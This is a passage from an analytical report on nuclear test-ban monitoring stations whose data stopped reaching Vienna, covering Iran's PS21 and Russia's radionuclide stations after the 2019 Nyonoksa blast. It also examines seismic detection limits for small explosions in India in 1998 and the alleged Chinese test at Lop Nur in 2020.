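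The other visits are weaker evidence. Zerbo's trips in December 2016 and January 2018 and Floyd's in October 2025 all included ceremonies for certificates that the Secretariat had already granted, so progress prompted the visits as much as it resulted from them. The 2018 visit went very well by CTBTO's account, but it did not prevent the longest known interruption in the data since transmission began.

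The contracts of August 2019 are a more convincing cause, because the Secretariat had something specific to offer and the data came back as soon as the two sides agreed. A political decision in Beijing may still have settled both the contracts and the data. The auxiliary stations at Sheshan and Xi'an may provide some further evidence, because the Commission won't pay for their operation. If the Secretariat certifies them and their data arrive without a similar gap, payment was probably less important in 2019 than it seems.

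## Iran: a certified station that stopped sending data

Iran's only certified station, PS21 near Tehran, stopped sending data in January 2002, and it is unclear whether it ever resumed. Iranian officials gave the Secretariat a legal reason for the stop, but Iran's ambassador in Vienna denied that the data had stopped. China's certified stations also stopped sending data, but resumed after more than a year.

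### Iran's five stations

The treaty assigns five stations and no laboratory to Iran. The table gives their status in 2025 from CTBTO's *Station Profiles*.

| Code | Place | Type | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PS21 | Tehran | Primary seismic | Certified |
| AS46 | Kerman | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| AS47 | Shushtar | Auxiliary seismic | Installed |
| IS29 | Tehran | Infrasound | Planned |
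| RN36 | Tehran | Radionuclide | Planned |

A March 2019 map (CTBTO, 2019) shows all five Iranian stations with the same status, so Iran's part of the network had not advanced in about six years. Its auxiliary stations were almost certainly still uncertified at the end of 2025. The station list accounts for all seven auxiliary stations that were installed but not certified then: four in China, two in Iran and one in Saudi Arabia.

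An asterisk on the list evidently marks the 40 radionuclide stations that are to measure noble gases first, and RN36 is one of them.

### When PS21 started and stopped

PS21 is near the village of Charan, 45 kilometres northwest of Tehran. Iran's International Institute of Earthquake Engineering and Seismology built it under contract to the Secretariat. It is a single station rather than an array, and it records ground motion in three directions.

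The Secretariat most likely certified PS21 around the end of 2001. CTBTO's web page announcing the certification is dated 15 April 2008, but the latest event it mentions is the upgrade of a Spanish station in November 2001. The 2008 date is probably when somebody moved the old announcement to a new website. The date matters because a station must be sending data to be certified, so a 2008 certification would mean that Iran had resumed transmission after 2002.

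That fits an AFP report in The Irish Times, *Iran denies breach of ban on nuclear testing*, which cites the Secretariat as saying that the station began working in December 2001 and stopped transmitting at the end of January. It stopped in 2002, since Disarmament Diplomacy reports that Wolfgang Hoffmann, then head of the Secretariat, told journalists on 11 April 2002 that no Iranian data had arrived since January.

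The December start is less certain. Stations normally send trial data for months before they are certified, and Disarmament Diplomacy describes Iran's earlier transmissions as regular. December may be when the station entered official service after its trial. In that case, PS21 sent data as a certified station for only a month or two.

The evidence for later years is thin and partly contradictory. In late 2009, the CTBTO wrote that all data from its certified facilities, by then more than 250, were reaching Vienna. Taken literally, this includes PS21, but it may only describe what certification normally involves. That December, a CTBTO spokeswoman said three stations existed in Iran but did not say whether they were sending data.

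The clearest later statement came from Iran in early 2018. Bahram Qasemi, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that the CTBTO had no "active center or monitoring equipment" in Iran and was receiving no information from there, according to the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune. He was responding to a report that foreigners were watching Iran's nuclear activities, so he had a reason to play down any cooperation. If he meant that no equipment was installed, he was wrong. But the Secretariat could easily have refuted a false claim that no data were being sent.

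There is also little sign of work on Iran's stations since then. CTBTO lists none of them among the stations that its staff or contractors visited in 2025, or among that year's 62 renovation projects. PS44 in Turkmenistan, which is eight years younger than PS21, was already being rebuilt. This is weak evidence, since an operator can maintain a station without outside help. But together, these reports suggest that PS21, which remains certified, was sending no data in 2002 and 2018, and perhaps for most of the time in between and since.

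### The question from parliament

Hoffmann said in April 2002 that the missing data worried him. Iranian officials had told the Secretariat that their parliament was asking whether Iran was legally required to send data, and that the government was trying to settle the matter. A CTBTO spokeswoman added that parliament's question concerned the period before the treaty's entry into force. She said the Secretariat knew of no political reason why the data had stopped.

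On 14 April Iran's state news agency carried a denial from Pirouz Hosseini, the country's ambassador in Vienna, which Disarmament Diplomacy and AFP report differently. In Disarmament Diplomacy's version, he denied that Iran had decided to stop sending data, which could be true even if the data had stopped while parliament and the government argued. In AFP's version, he called the Secretariat's information "erroneous" and said Iran had always supplied data. That claim is hard to believe, because the Secretariat could see that the data were missing and Iranian officials had given it an explanation for the stoppage.

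Parliament's question was fair, since the 1996 resolution does not clearly oblige hosts to send data before the treaty takes effect. This explains why Iran felt free to stop sending data. It does not explain why Iran stopped in January 2002, because the same was also true when Iran let the Secretariat build the station.

Politics may explain the timing. Disarmament Diplomacy suggests that the Iranian parliament was reacting in part to the American decision in August 2001 to withdraw from the Commission's work on on-site inspections. The data also stopped at about the time President George W. Bush placed Iran in an "axis of evil" in his speech on 29 January 2002. That may be a coincidence, and parliament could have had doubts for months.

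Iran has kept to a similar legal position since. In 2018 its ambassador called for strict respect for the Commission's preparatory nature. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna argued in *Iran Statment before 66th CTBTO PrepCom* (2026) that the Secretariat must not act in a way that "implies or anticipates" the treaty's implementation. It warned that doing so could give some nuclear-armed states less reason to ratify, since they would already have the treaty's benefits.

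This argument has some merit, because a government that can already see the monitoring data gains less by ratifying. But it is a poor reason for withholding data from one station, since the United States is unlikely to ratify the treaty to get recordings from Charan. Iran could also help end the provisional period by ratifying, as it is one of the nine states whose ratification is still missing.

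Iran's principles also seem to allow transmission. Gharib Abadi (2018), in *Statement At the 51st Session of the Preparatory Commission of CTBTO*, said that use of the network's data should support developing and testing the verification system. Sending station data to Vienna for testing serves that purpose. Iran could agree to this without conceding any duty to send data, much as China and the United States supply data without having ratified the treaty.

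### Sanctions on communications equipment

Even if Iran wanted to resume sending data, its stations would need a working link to Vienna. CTBTO (2017) told American regulators that it had appointed Hughes Network Systems, a Maryland company, to design, build and run the third generation of its communications network. US export rules therefore applied to the equipment for Iranian stations, even though the customer was an international organization in Austria.

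Al-Monitor (2018) reported that the US deputy secretary of state, John Sullivan, had signed a waiver for exports of broadband networks, satellite dishes and wireless equipment to Iran's stations. Without a waiver, American laws restricted selling Iran "dual-use" goods, civilian goods that could also help a weapons programme.

The need for this waiver can't explain why PS21 stopped sending data in 2002, when it already had a working link. It could explain why a later return was difficult, if the old equipment no longer suited the new network. It is unclear whether Hughes delivered anything under the waiver. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and began to restore the sanctions it had lifted, which probably made any deliveries harder. In 2025 the Commission began preparing to move to a fourth generation of the network. If an American company wins that contract,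 it may again need permission to supply Iran.

Coverage of the waiver also made the stations sound more intrusive than they are. According to the Financial Tribune, Al-Monitor said they let American policymakers watch Iran's nuclear activity in real time. A seismometer cannot detect uranium enrichment, which was the main concern of the nuclear deal. Al-Monitor's report also wrongly listed Kerman and Shushtar as certified. Qasemi called the report "incorrect" and "skewed", and he was right on these points.

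### PS44 and the charge of espionage

Iranian officials had been suspicious of the network for years. Abolfazl Zohrehvand, an adviser to Iran's chief nuclear negotiator Saeed Jalili, called the test ban an "espionage treaty" in December 2009, a week after the Secretariat announced that PS44 was complete. PS44 stands a few miles inside Turkmenistan, and he said its purpose was clearly to monitor Iran. According to an Associated Press report in The Jerusalem Post, he considered the treaty even more dangerous than the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider rights to inspect nuclear sites.

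Annika Thunborg, a CTBTO spokeswoman, replied that the network monitors the whole world, not particular countries. She added that negotiators, including Iran's, had chosen the site between 1994 and 1996. The station's completion therefore had nothing to do with the 2009 dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

Zohrehvand was right that PS44 can monitor Iran. Any sensitive seismic station so close to the border would record explosions in Iran, and the negotiators wanted a network that covered every country. But espionage is usually secret, and little about PS44 is. Annex 1 lists the station, and Iran, as a signatory, is entitled to the same data as the United States. The comparison with the Additional Protocol is also odd, since a seismometer in Turkmenistan doesn't give inspectors access to buildings in Iran. Zohrehvand may have been thinking of the on-site inspections that the treaty will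 allow once it is in force.

A better security argument is that PS21, a sensitive station near the capital, also records quarry blasts, accidents and perhaps some military explosions, which Iran may not want foreigners to study. But foreign stations can already record the larger events, so switching off PS21 hides only small ones near it.

### Can stations in other countries cover Iran?

In April 2002 the Secretariat played down the loss of PS21. Its spokeswoman said it had stations elsewhere and would know "immediately" if anything happened in Iran. This was a bold claim, since PS44 would not exist for another seven years and Disarmament Diplomacy reports that only about 87 stations and National Data Centres then had a satellite link to Vienna.

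Two earthquakes in Iran on 5 October 2024 were a good test of the claim. Iran had fired missiles at Israel four days earlier, and rumours spread that it had now tested a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association reports that the CTBTO released its data and analysis on 7 October.

CTBTO (2024) put the first earthquake at magnitude 4.0 and the second, almost 16 hours later, at 4.2. Analysts used data from more than 25 stations and found both events consistent with earlier earthquakes in the area, including those of August 2015 (magnitude 4.2) and January 2018 (magnitude 4.1). The announcement places both 2024 earthquakes in the northern province of Semnan, but its coordinates put the first about 500 kilometres southeast of the second, outside the province. Either the province or the coordinates given for the first earthquake must be wrong, though this doesn't affect the number of stations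 that detected the events.

CTBTO did not name the stations, so it is unclear whether PS21 was among them. This makes little difference, because at least 25 other stations recorded the earthquakes. For events of this size, that is good evidence for the Secretariat's claim.

A rough conversion shows what size of explosion this covers. For a well-contained explosion in hard rock, seismologists often use a formula such as

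*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*,

where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. An explosion of 500 tonnes, or half a kiloton, then has a magnitude of 4.2, the same as the second earthquake. In regions with many earthquakes, such as Iran, the rock often weakens the signal more, and the magnitude may be about half a unit lower. A magnitude of 4.2 would then mean about 2 kilotons.

The earthquakes were therefore at least as large as explosions that the network should detect anyway. In April 2026, Robert Floyd told journalists that the network would detect any explosion of 500 tonnes or more, but that his staff were "way less confident" about smaller ones (Abdulla, *UN nuclear watchdog admits it can't catch every nuclear test*).

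The hard-rock formula gives a magnitude of 3.7 for a 100-tonne explosion, whose signal would be about a third as strong as the second earthquake's. A 10-tonne explosion would have a magnitude just under 3 and a signal about an eighteenth as strong as the earthquake's. Most of the 25 stations might then record only noise. If three or four still detected the explosion, one more station nearby could greatly improve the chance of locating it, as the earlier coverage calculation showed. PS21 is about 150 kilometres from the second earthquake, so it would be especially useful for a small event in that area.

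Small events are also harder to identify. In 2024 analysts could compare the recordings with those of similar earthquakes nearby. If a faint signal came from a place with no similar earthquakes on record, they might detect the event but be unable to rule out an explosion. PS21 could therefore help Iran as well as its critics, because a clear recording from close by might disprove a false accusation.

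Foreign stations are a poorer substitute for RN36. On CTBTO's list, the nearest certified station marked for noble gas equipment is at Dubna, near Moscow, roughly 2,500 kilometres from Tehran. The station at Kuwait City is much closer, but it is not one of the 40 meant to have that equipment. Winds over Iran often blow from the west, so they would usually carry xenon away from both stations. If Iran conducted an underground test, seismic stations abroad would probably detect it unless it was very small, but proving that it was nuclear might take longer or never be possible.

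### War and the dispute with inspectors

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran and struck its nuclear facilities on the first day. The war lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. Iran condemned the attacks in statements to the Commission and its technical working group in March, June and August, but did not mention damage to its monitoring stations in any of them. Iran would have had an obvious reason to complain if a bomb had hit one, so PS21 probably survived, though it may not still work.

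Iran continued to participate in the Commission after the war began. In *Iran Statement at 66th Working Group B of CTBTO* (2026), delivered less than two weeks after the attacks began, Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna called the Secretariat's measurements of background xenon a temporary project and urged it not to start new ones until the signatories agreed on guidance.

In August, Iran asked for more training and planned to send a representative to an inspection exercise in Namibia, according to *Iran Statement at 67th Working Group B of the CTBTO* (2026), published by its mission to the UN in Vienna. But it repeated that the Secretariat should not act as if the treaty were in force. In November, its ambassador, Reza Najafi, complained that disarmament bodies had kept silent about the attacks and said this undermined the treaty's purpose, according to Press TV's *Iran slams disarmament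 bodies for silence over attacks on its nuclear sites* (2026).

Iran's dispute with the IAEA is a separate matter, although the IAEA and the test ban organization are both in Vienna. The IAEA checks that Iran does not divert nuclear material to weapons. In November 2025 its board demanded access and information, and Najafi replied that Iran had already opened all its undamaged facilities, according to AFP's *Iran envoy says new UN resolution will have 'negative impact'* (2025). In September 2026 the agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to International Business Times' *UN Watchdog Says Iran Is Not Cooperating With Investigation Into Uranium Traces* (2026). Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the damaged sites in late October, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council* (2026).

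The IAEA could take this step because Iran's duty to accept its inspections is already in force. The Commission cannot make a comparable complaint about PS21 until the test ban treaty enters into force. There is no sign that the dispute has affected the monitoring stations, which had already been stalled for years when it began. But while inspectors cannot enter the damaged sites, other governments know less about Iran's nuclear work and have more reason to want reliable evidence of whether Iran has tested a weapon.

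## Russia: radionuclide stations that fell silent in August 2019

China's and Iran's stations stopped sending data for long periods during disputes about contracts and the law. In Russia, five of the seven working radionuclide stations stopped sending data within five days of an explosion that released radioactivity. According to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019), the Defence Ministry ran both the stations and the weapons test that caused the explosion.

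### From the explosion to the first returning data

At about 06:00 GMT on 8 August 2019, sensors in Norway, Sweden and Finland recorded an explosion near Nyonoksa, a village beside a missile test site on the White Sea (Military Times, *An explosion, a spike in radiation, evacuation preparations*, 2019). One seismic and three infrasound stations of the monitoring system detected it. In Severodvinsk, 25 kilometres to the east, radiation rose to as much as 16 times its usual level but fell back within hours. The Defence Ministry said radiation was normal.

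On 10 August, Rosatom, the state nuclear company, announced that five of its employees had died in an accident with an "isotope power source". The stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting the same day. According to Gordon's *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (2019), the Secretariat immediately contacted the operators, who reported "communication and network issues".

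On 13 August, three more stations stopped sending data, at Bilibino, Peleduy and Zalesovo, according to a timeline by Krzyzaniak (2019). Early news reports left out Peleduy and so counted four silent stations in total.

On 18 August, Gordon's article in the Wall Street Journal made the gap public. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the Secretariat, wrote on Twitter that his staff were working with the operators to address "technical problems". He also posted a simulation of where the wind might have carried radioactive material.

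On 20 August, Zerbo announced that Peleduy and Bilibino were transmitting again and "backfilling" data, or sending recordings they had stored. He praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators. Dubna and Kirov were still off the next day.

### The stations and the plume

The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* lists when Zerbo's simulated plume reached each station. The table compares these arrival times with the outages.

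| Station | Predicted arrival of the plume (GMT) | Stopped sending | Resumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dubna (RN61) | 10 August, 12:00 | 10 August | Still off on 21 August |
| Kirov (RN54) | 11 August, 12:00 | 10 August | Still off on 21 August |
| Zalesovo (RN59) | 13 August, 18:00 | 13 August | Unclear |
| Peleduy (RN56) | Not given | 13 August | By 20 August |
| Bilibino (RN57) | Off the map, perhaps 15–18 August | 13 August | By 20 August |
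| Norilsk (RN55) | 15–18 August | Not yet in operation | – |
| Ussuriysk (RN58) | Away from the plume | Kept sending | – |
| Kamchatka (RN60) | Away from the plume | Kept sending | – |

It is unclear whether Zalesovo was back by 20 August. Meduza counted a station in the Altai region, where Zalesovo is, among those that were, but Zerbo named only Peleduy and Bilibino.

The match is close for Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo. It is looser for Peleduy and Bilibino, which were also the first to come back.

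If officials stopped the data to hide the plume, they acted on a forecast, because nobody in Moscow or Vienna could yet have seen the plume in a finished measurement from Dubna or Kirov. A filter has to rest before it is counted, so particles that reached Dubna at noon on 10 August could not have appeared in a full spectrum before about noon on 12 August, two days after the station stopped sending data. At Kirov the gap was nearly three days.

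### A fault in the network

The operators' explanation is possible. Peleduy and Bilibino had stored data to send, so their instruments had apparently kept measuring while the connection was down. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) also records that the Secretariat revalidated Peleduy that year after an equipment replacement. But the stored data would look the same in Vienna if somebody had blocked the connection.

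Separate faults are a very unlikely explanation for the outages at five stations. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, reports a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found such a coincidence extraordinarily unlikely. For a simplified version, suppose each station has one long outage a year, at a random time. The chance that it begins in a given four-day window is 4/365, or about 1.1 per cent. The chance that outages begin at five or more of seven stations in that window is then about 21 × 0.011⁵, or three in a billion.

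This calculation assumes that the stations failed independently, but the operators blamed the network. A single network fault could cut off data from several stations if their data share part of the route to Vienna. That is much more likely than three in a billion, but it would still be an odd fault, because it would have to occur on two dates three days apart, affect sites thousands of kilometres from each other, and miss both of the working stations that were clear of the plume.

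### The right to withhold

On 20 August Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said that handing over data from the stations was "entirely voluntary for any country" (Euronews, 2019). A spokesperson for the Secretariat agreed that data sharing was "not binding" (Finnegan, 2019, *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*). Ryabkov also said that the accident was no business of the test ban organization, whose mandate does not cover weapons development.

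Ryabkov defended Russia's right to stop sending the data but did not explain why the transmissions stopped. A government whose network had broken down would not need this defence, though he may only have been answering a journalist's legal question. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he had no precise information about the transmissions but was confident that the responsible agencies had done their job, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says It Won't Share Rocket Explosion Data as Suspicions Swirl* (2019).

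### Deliberate withholding

Most outside experts suspected that Russia had cut off the stations on purpose. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought it probably wanted to obscure the technical details of a missile engine. Pollack added that it might have wanted to avoid embarrassment and alarm at home. Michael Schöppner, a scientist in Vienna who worked closely with the CTBTO, pointed out in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) that the silent stations were the ones in the path of air from the accident.

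All of this is inference from the pattern and the motive. An unnamed nuclear industry source told the Russian website Znak that the stations "may have" stopped intentionally to hide the isotopes, but that is also only a suspicion. Zerbo never publicly accused Russia, but this is weak evidence of what he believed, because the Secretariat needed the operators' help to get the data back.

Deliberate withholding is the best explanation for Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo. All three stopped sending data on or just before the day the plume was due, and the ministry that operated them had a reason to withhold it. The case is weaker for Peleduy and Bilibino, which were offline for about a week and then sent stored data.

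### Evidence that could settle the question

Some evidence of why the radionuclide stations stopped transmitting may already be in Vienna. Annex 1 also lists seismic and infrasound stations at Zalesovo, an infrasound station at Dubna and a seismic station at Peleduy. If these kept transmitting while the radionuclide stations next to them did not, a failed communications link at the site would be an unlikely cause. The Secretariat's public statements mentioned only radionuclide stations, so the others may have been working.

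The operators could also release equipment logs and repair records. If the fault was real, these should show error messages, a diagnosis and perhaps a replaced part, with dates that match the outage.

A complete set of signed spectra from all five stations for the missing period would be consistent with a network fault, but also with a decision to withhold the data for a few weeks. Gaps only on the days when the plume passed would be strong evidence of concealment. If the operators kept the filters from those days, foreign laboratories could still measure any caesium-137 on them, because its half-life is about 30 years.

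Zerbo's announcement is good evidence that Peleduy and Bilibino delivered at least some of their missing data. It is not publicly known whether Dubna, Kirov and Zalesovo ever did. Governments that have signed the treaty can find out from the IDC's archive.

### A secret outside the treaty

The accident was almost certainly not a nuclear test. In October 2019 Thomas DiNanno, a US State Department official, said a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed, where it had lain since a failed test in early 2018. Many analysts had already identified the missile as the Burevestnik, which President Vladimir Putin had presented in 2018 as having virtually unlimited range. The treaty does not ban such missiles or reactor accidents.

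A radionuclide station built to detect nuclear tests also picks up radioactive isotopes from other sources. A bomb, a reactor and a radioisotope battery, which makes electricity from the heat of natural decay, each release a different mixture of isotopes, so the mixture can indicate the source. Every signatory receives the data, so a station could give the United States information about a secret Russian engine.

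On 26 August, Russia's weather agency reported that strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140 had been present in Severodvinsk on the day of the accident. Nuclear fission produces all four, and barium-139 has a half-life of only 83 minutes, so the fission must have been recent. A radioisotope battery would not have released this mixture, which undermined Rosatom's talk of an "isotope power source". But Pollack notes that little else about the engine can be inferred from the four isotopes. A fuller set of measurements might have revealed much more, so Russia still had a reason to withhold the stations' data.

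Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher at the Middlebury Institute, saw "no point" in the attempt because the international network is too dense for one country to hide an event, according to a Reuters report in The Fiji Times. He was right that Russia could not hide the accident, but its details were easier to conceal. The best-placed stations outside Russia were in Mongolia and northern China, and the simulated plume did not reach Ulaanbaatar until 18 August. Strontium-91 has a half-life of about 9.7 hours, so about 2 per cent of it would have been left when the air reached Dubna, but practically none after the ten-day journey to Mongolia. The plume would also have been far more dilute by then.

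Other international channels did not supply the missing information. A 1986 convention requires states to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. According to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019), Russia told the agency that the convention did not apply because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

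Russia's position has some support in the test ban treaty. Paragraph 7 of Article IV gives states the right to prevent the disclosure of confidential information unrelated to the treaty, and the design of a missile engine seems to qualify. If the treaty were in force, Russia could cite this paragraph against its duty to provide data.

Stations are supposed to send a spectrum every day, whatever has happened. If a host withheld one as unrelated to the treaty, other states couldn't check that claim without seeing the spectrum. A gap in the data looks the same whether the host is protecting a missile engine or hiding a nuclear test. In 2019, seismic and infrasound recordings and Russia's admission of an accident helped limit suspicion. Such evidence would help less after a very small underground test, when xenon might be the only proof.

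Withholding data can also backfire on the host. The silence at Dubna and Kirov drew attention to the accident, and Lewis argued that people underrate how verification makes "guilty parties act guilty". A gap in the data attracts the most attention when several stations stop together. Ordinary outages are common enough that a host that silenced only one station for a few days might go unnoticed.

### Russia as a host since 2019

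Work on Russia's stations continued despite the outage. The radionuclide station at Norilsk, which would have been in the plume's path, was fully installed by the end of 2019. In December 2023 the CTBTO Secretariat announced in *Russia's last global monitoring system station is installed, sending data* that Russia's whole segment, 31 stations and a laboratory, was complete.

The last station, AS92, took 13 years. It is an auxiliary seismic station at Yuzhno-Sakhalinsk, on an island off Russia's Pacific coast. Construction began in May 2021, stopped that September over a permit to clear forest, and resumed in May 2023, then paused again while workers transplanted some protected plants. The Secretariat built the station with the Defence Ministry's Special Monitoring Service and two contractors, one of them Canadian. This cooperation continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in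 2022.

By then Russia had withdrawn its ratification of the treaty. The lower house of parliament passed the law on 18 October 2023, and the withdrawal took effect on 3 November, according to the United Nations' *Russian Federation* (2023). Ryabkov said in TASS's *Russia has not withdrawn signature to CTBT* that the aim was to restore "balance" with the United States, which has never ratified the treaty.

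Russia remains a signatory and a member of the Commission. Floyd (2023), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, called the vote "deeply regrettable" but recorded Russia's commitment to keep operating all its stations and to share their data with all states. Withdrawing ratification changed little for the stations, because ratification had not created an enforceable duty to send data before the treaty enters into force. Russia's commitment is compatible with Ryabkov's view that sending data is voluntary, so it does not rule out another interruption like the one in 2019.

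Public statements suggest that Russia has largely kept this promise. In November 2024, a year after the withdrawal, Floyd told the news agency dpa that Russia was still cooperating and that 32 Russian stations were providing data, a figure that evidently includes the laboratory. Ghana News Agency's *Russia cooperating with nuclear watchdogs despite ban treaty exit* (2024) carried the interview.

In the second quarter of 2025, operators of Russia's seismic and infrasound stations attended a technical training programme in Dubna. CTBTO reports that the Commission was also replacing equipment at Peleduy and Bilibino that year and made an urgent purchase for the radionuclide station at Norilsk. New equipment should make ordinary breakdowns rarer, so if several stations suddenly stopped sending data, it would be harder to blame a fault.

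## Detecting explosions without the host's data: India in 1998 and Lop Nur in 2020

When Russia's radionuclide stations stopped sending data in 2019, other states still had seismic and infrasound recordings of the explosion. They have much less evidence when an explosion is small and underground.

India hosted no monitoring stations when it announced five nuclear tests in May 1998, because it had withdrawn from the network two years earlier. China had five certified stations on 22 June 2020, when the United States says China secretly tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur, but none was near the site. In each case the most useful recording came from a seismic station in a neighbouring country, more than 700 kilometres from the test site.

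### How a signal weakens with distance

A seismic wave weakens because it spreads out and because the rock turns some of its energy into heat. A simple model of its amplitude *A* at distance *r* is

*A* ∝ (1/*r*) × e^(−π*fr*/*Qv*),

where *f* is the frequency, *v* is the speed of the wave, and *Q* is a number that is higher for rock that absorbs less energy. A wave loses roughly the same share of its energy in every cycle, so high-frequency waves fade sooner.

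If a 5-hertz wave travels at 8 kilometres per second and *Q* is 1,000, all illustrative values, its amplitude at 800 kilometres is about a thirteenth of what it was at 200 kilometres, a loss of 1.1 magnitude units. A 1-hertz wave would keep about a fifth of its amplitude. By the formula used for Iran, magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so an explosion 800 kilometres from a station would have to be about 30 times as powerful as one 200 kilometres away to produce the same 5-hertz signal.

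This matters most for small explosions, whose low-frequency waves are usually lost in background noise. Kitov (2026) notes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* that the network relies on high-frequency waves at regional distances to detect the weakest events. A large explosion also sends strong low-frequency waves deep into the Earth, where they lose little energy, so stations on other continents can record them.

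### India, May 1998

On 11 May 1998 India set off three devices at once at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The monitoring network was still a prototype, and the experimental data centre in Virginia used its recordings to put the combined magnitude at 5.0. Dozens of stations outside India recorded the explosions, including one at Nilore in Pakistan, about 740 kilometres to the north. India claimed a total yield of about 60 kilotons, several times what most foreign seismologists inferred from the signals, but nobody doubted that it had conducted a nuclear test.

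Two days later India announced two more explosions, of about 500 and 300 tonnes. This time no station outside India reported a signal.

A recording with no signal can still set an upper limit on the size of an explosion. Analysts measure the noise at the time the wave should have arrived and work out how large a signal it could have hidden. The explosions of 11 May helped by showing how strongly a blast at Pokhran registers at Nilore. Seismologists who examined the Nilore data put the limit for 13 May at roughly 100 tonnes if India fired the devices in loose sand, and lower if it fired them in hard rock.

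India's own figures raise a similar problem. If 60 kilotons produced a magnitude of 5.0, then 800 tonnes in similar ground should have produced about 3.6. In 2020 a station in Kazakhstan recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at about the same distance. Its signal would have been only a seventh as strong as that of a magnitude 3.6 event. The Kazakh station is an array, which helps it detect weak signals, but Kitov puts the gain from a 16-sensor array at a factor of four at best, too little to account for the sevenfold difference.

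So either the explosions of 13 May were much smaller than India announced, or the ground strongly muffled them, or both. The missing signal doesn't show that India invented the tests, and if it did conduct them, the foreign stations failed to detect two nuclear explosions.

### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shaking. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

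On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT. ThePrint's *‘Not consistent with earthquake’* (2026) identifies the station as PS23, 720 kilometres from the test site, and reports that Yeaw ruled out mining blasts and earthquakes. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* reports that he saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion.

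China denies the charge. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, called it "completely groundless" on 11 February and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, repeated the denial on 25 February (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026*, 2026).

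In a Secretariat statement on 6 February, Robert Floyd said that the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. In a second statement on 17 February, he said that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18 GMT (CTBTO 2026). He said the network can currently identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. These events were "far below that level", so the Secretariat could not assess their cause with confidence from the data.

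In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why the Secretariat mentioned the two events only in its second statement. The most likely reason is that the United States had at first made public only a date, and a faint signal is much easier to find when you know which minute to examine. Kitov, who reprocessed the network's data for that period, searched three whole days of data because he knew neither the hour nor the time zone.

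### A weak signal at a single station

Analysts had little to work with, as NORSAR found the disputed signals at only one station. By comparison, according to Kitov, the IDC's analysts matched 19 separate wave arrivals to a magnitude 3.9 event that occurred northwest of the test site at 10:38 GMT, 80 minutes after the disputed signals. The waves from that event were about 13 times as strong as those of a magnitude 2.75 event.

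A single array can locate an event, but not very precisely. Analysts combine the direction of the waves with the distance to the event, which they calculate from the delay between the faster compressional waves and the slower shear waves. At 720 kilometres, an error of 5 degrees in the direction moves the estimated epicentre by 63 kilometres, and an error of one second in the delay moves it by about 11 kilometres.

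The Secretariat's coordinates put the two events about 59 kilometres apart, and Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* notes that both are more than 100 kilometres from the former test site. Measurement error could easily account for the distance between the events, but it would have to be unusually large to account for their distance from the test site, though NORSAR also says that nobody can fix the epicentre precisely.

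The types of wave recorded give some support to the American claim. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces mostly compressional waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slips sideways along a fault, usually produces strong shear waves. NORSAR found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves. It noted that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

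Foreign stations can provide much better evidence about a stronger event. On 27 February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 earthquake near Lop Nur produced waves about 110 times as strong as those from a magnitude 2.75 event. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) found that the waves recorded in Central Asia resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests.

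The 12-second gap between the two signals has more than one possible explanation. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from a German foreign policy institute, attributes the first signal to an explosion in a cavity and the second to the cavity's collapse. That is possible, but SWP treats it as established. SWP also places the epicentre beneath the test site, which does not match the Secretariat's coordinates. Stone (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing*, notes that two small earthquakes close together can produce the same pattern.

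### How large could the explosion have been?

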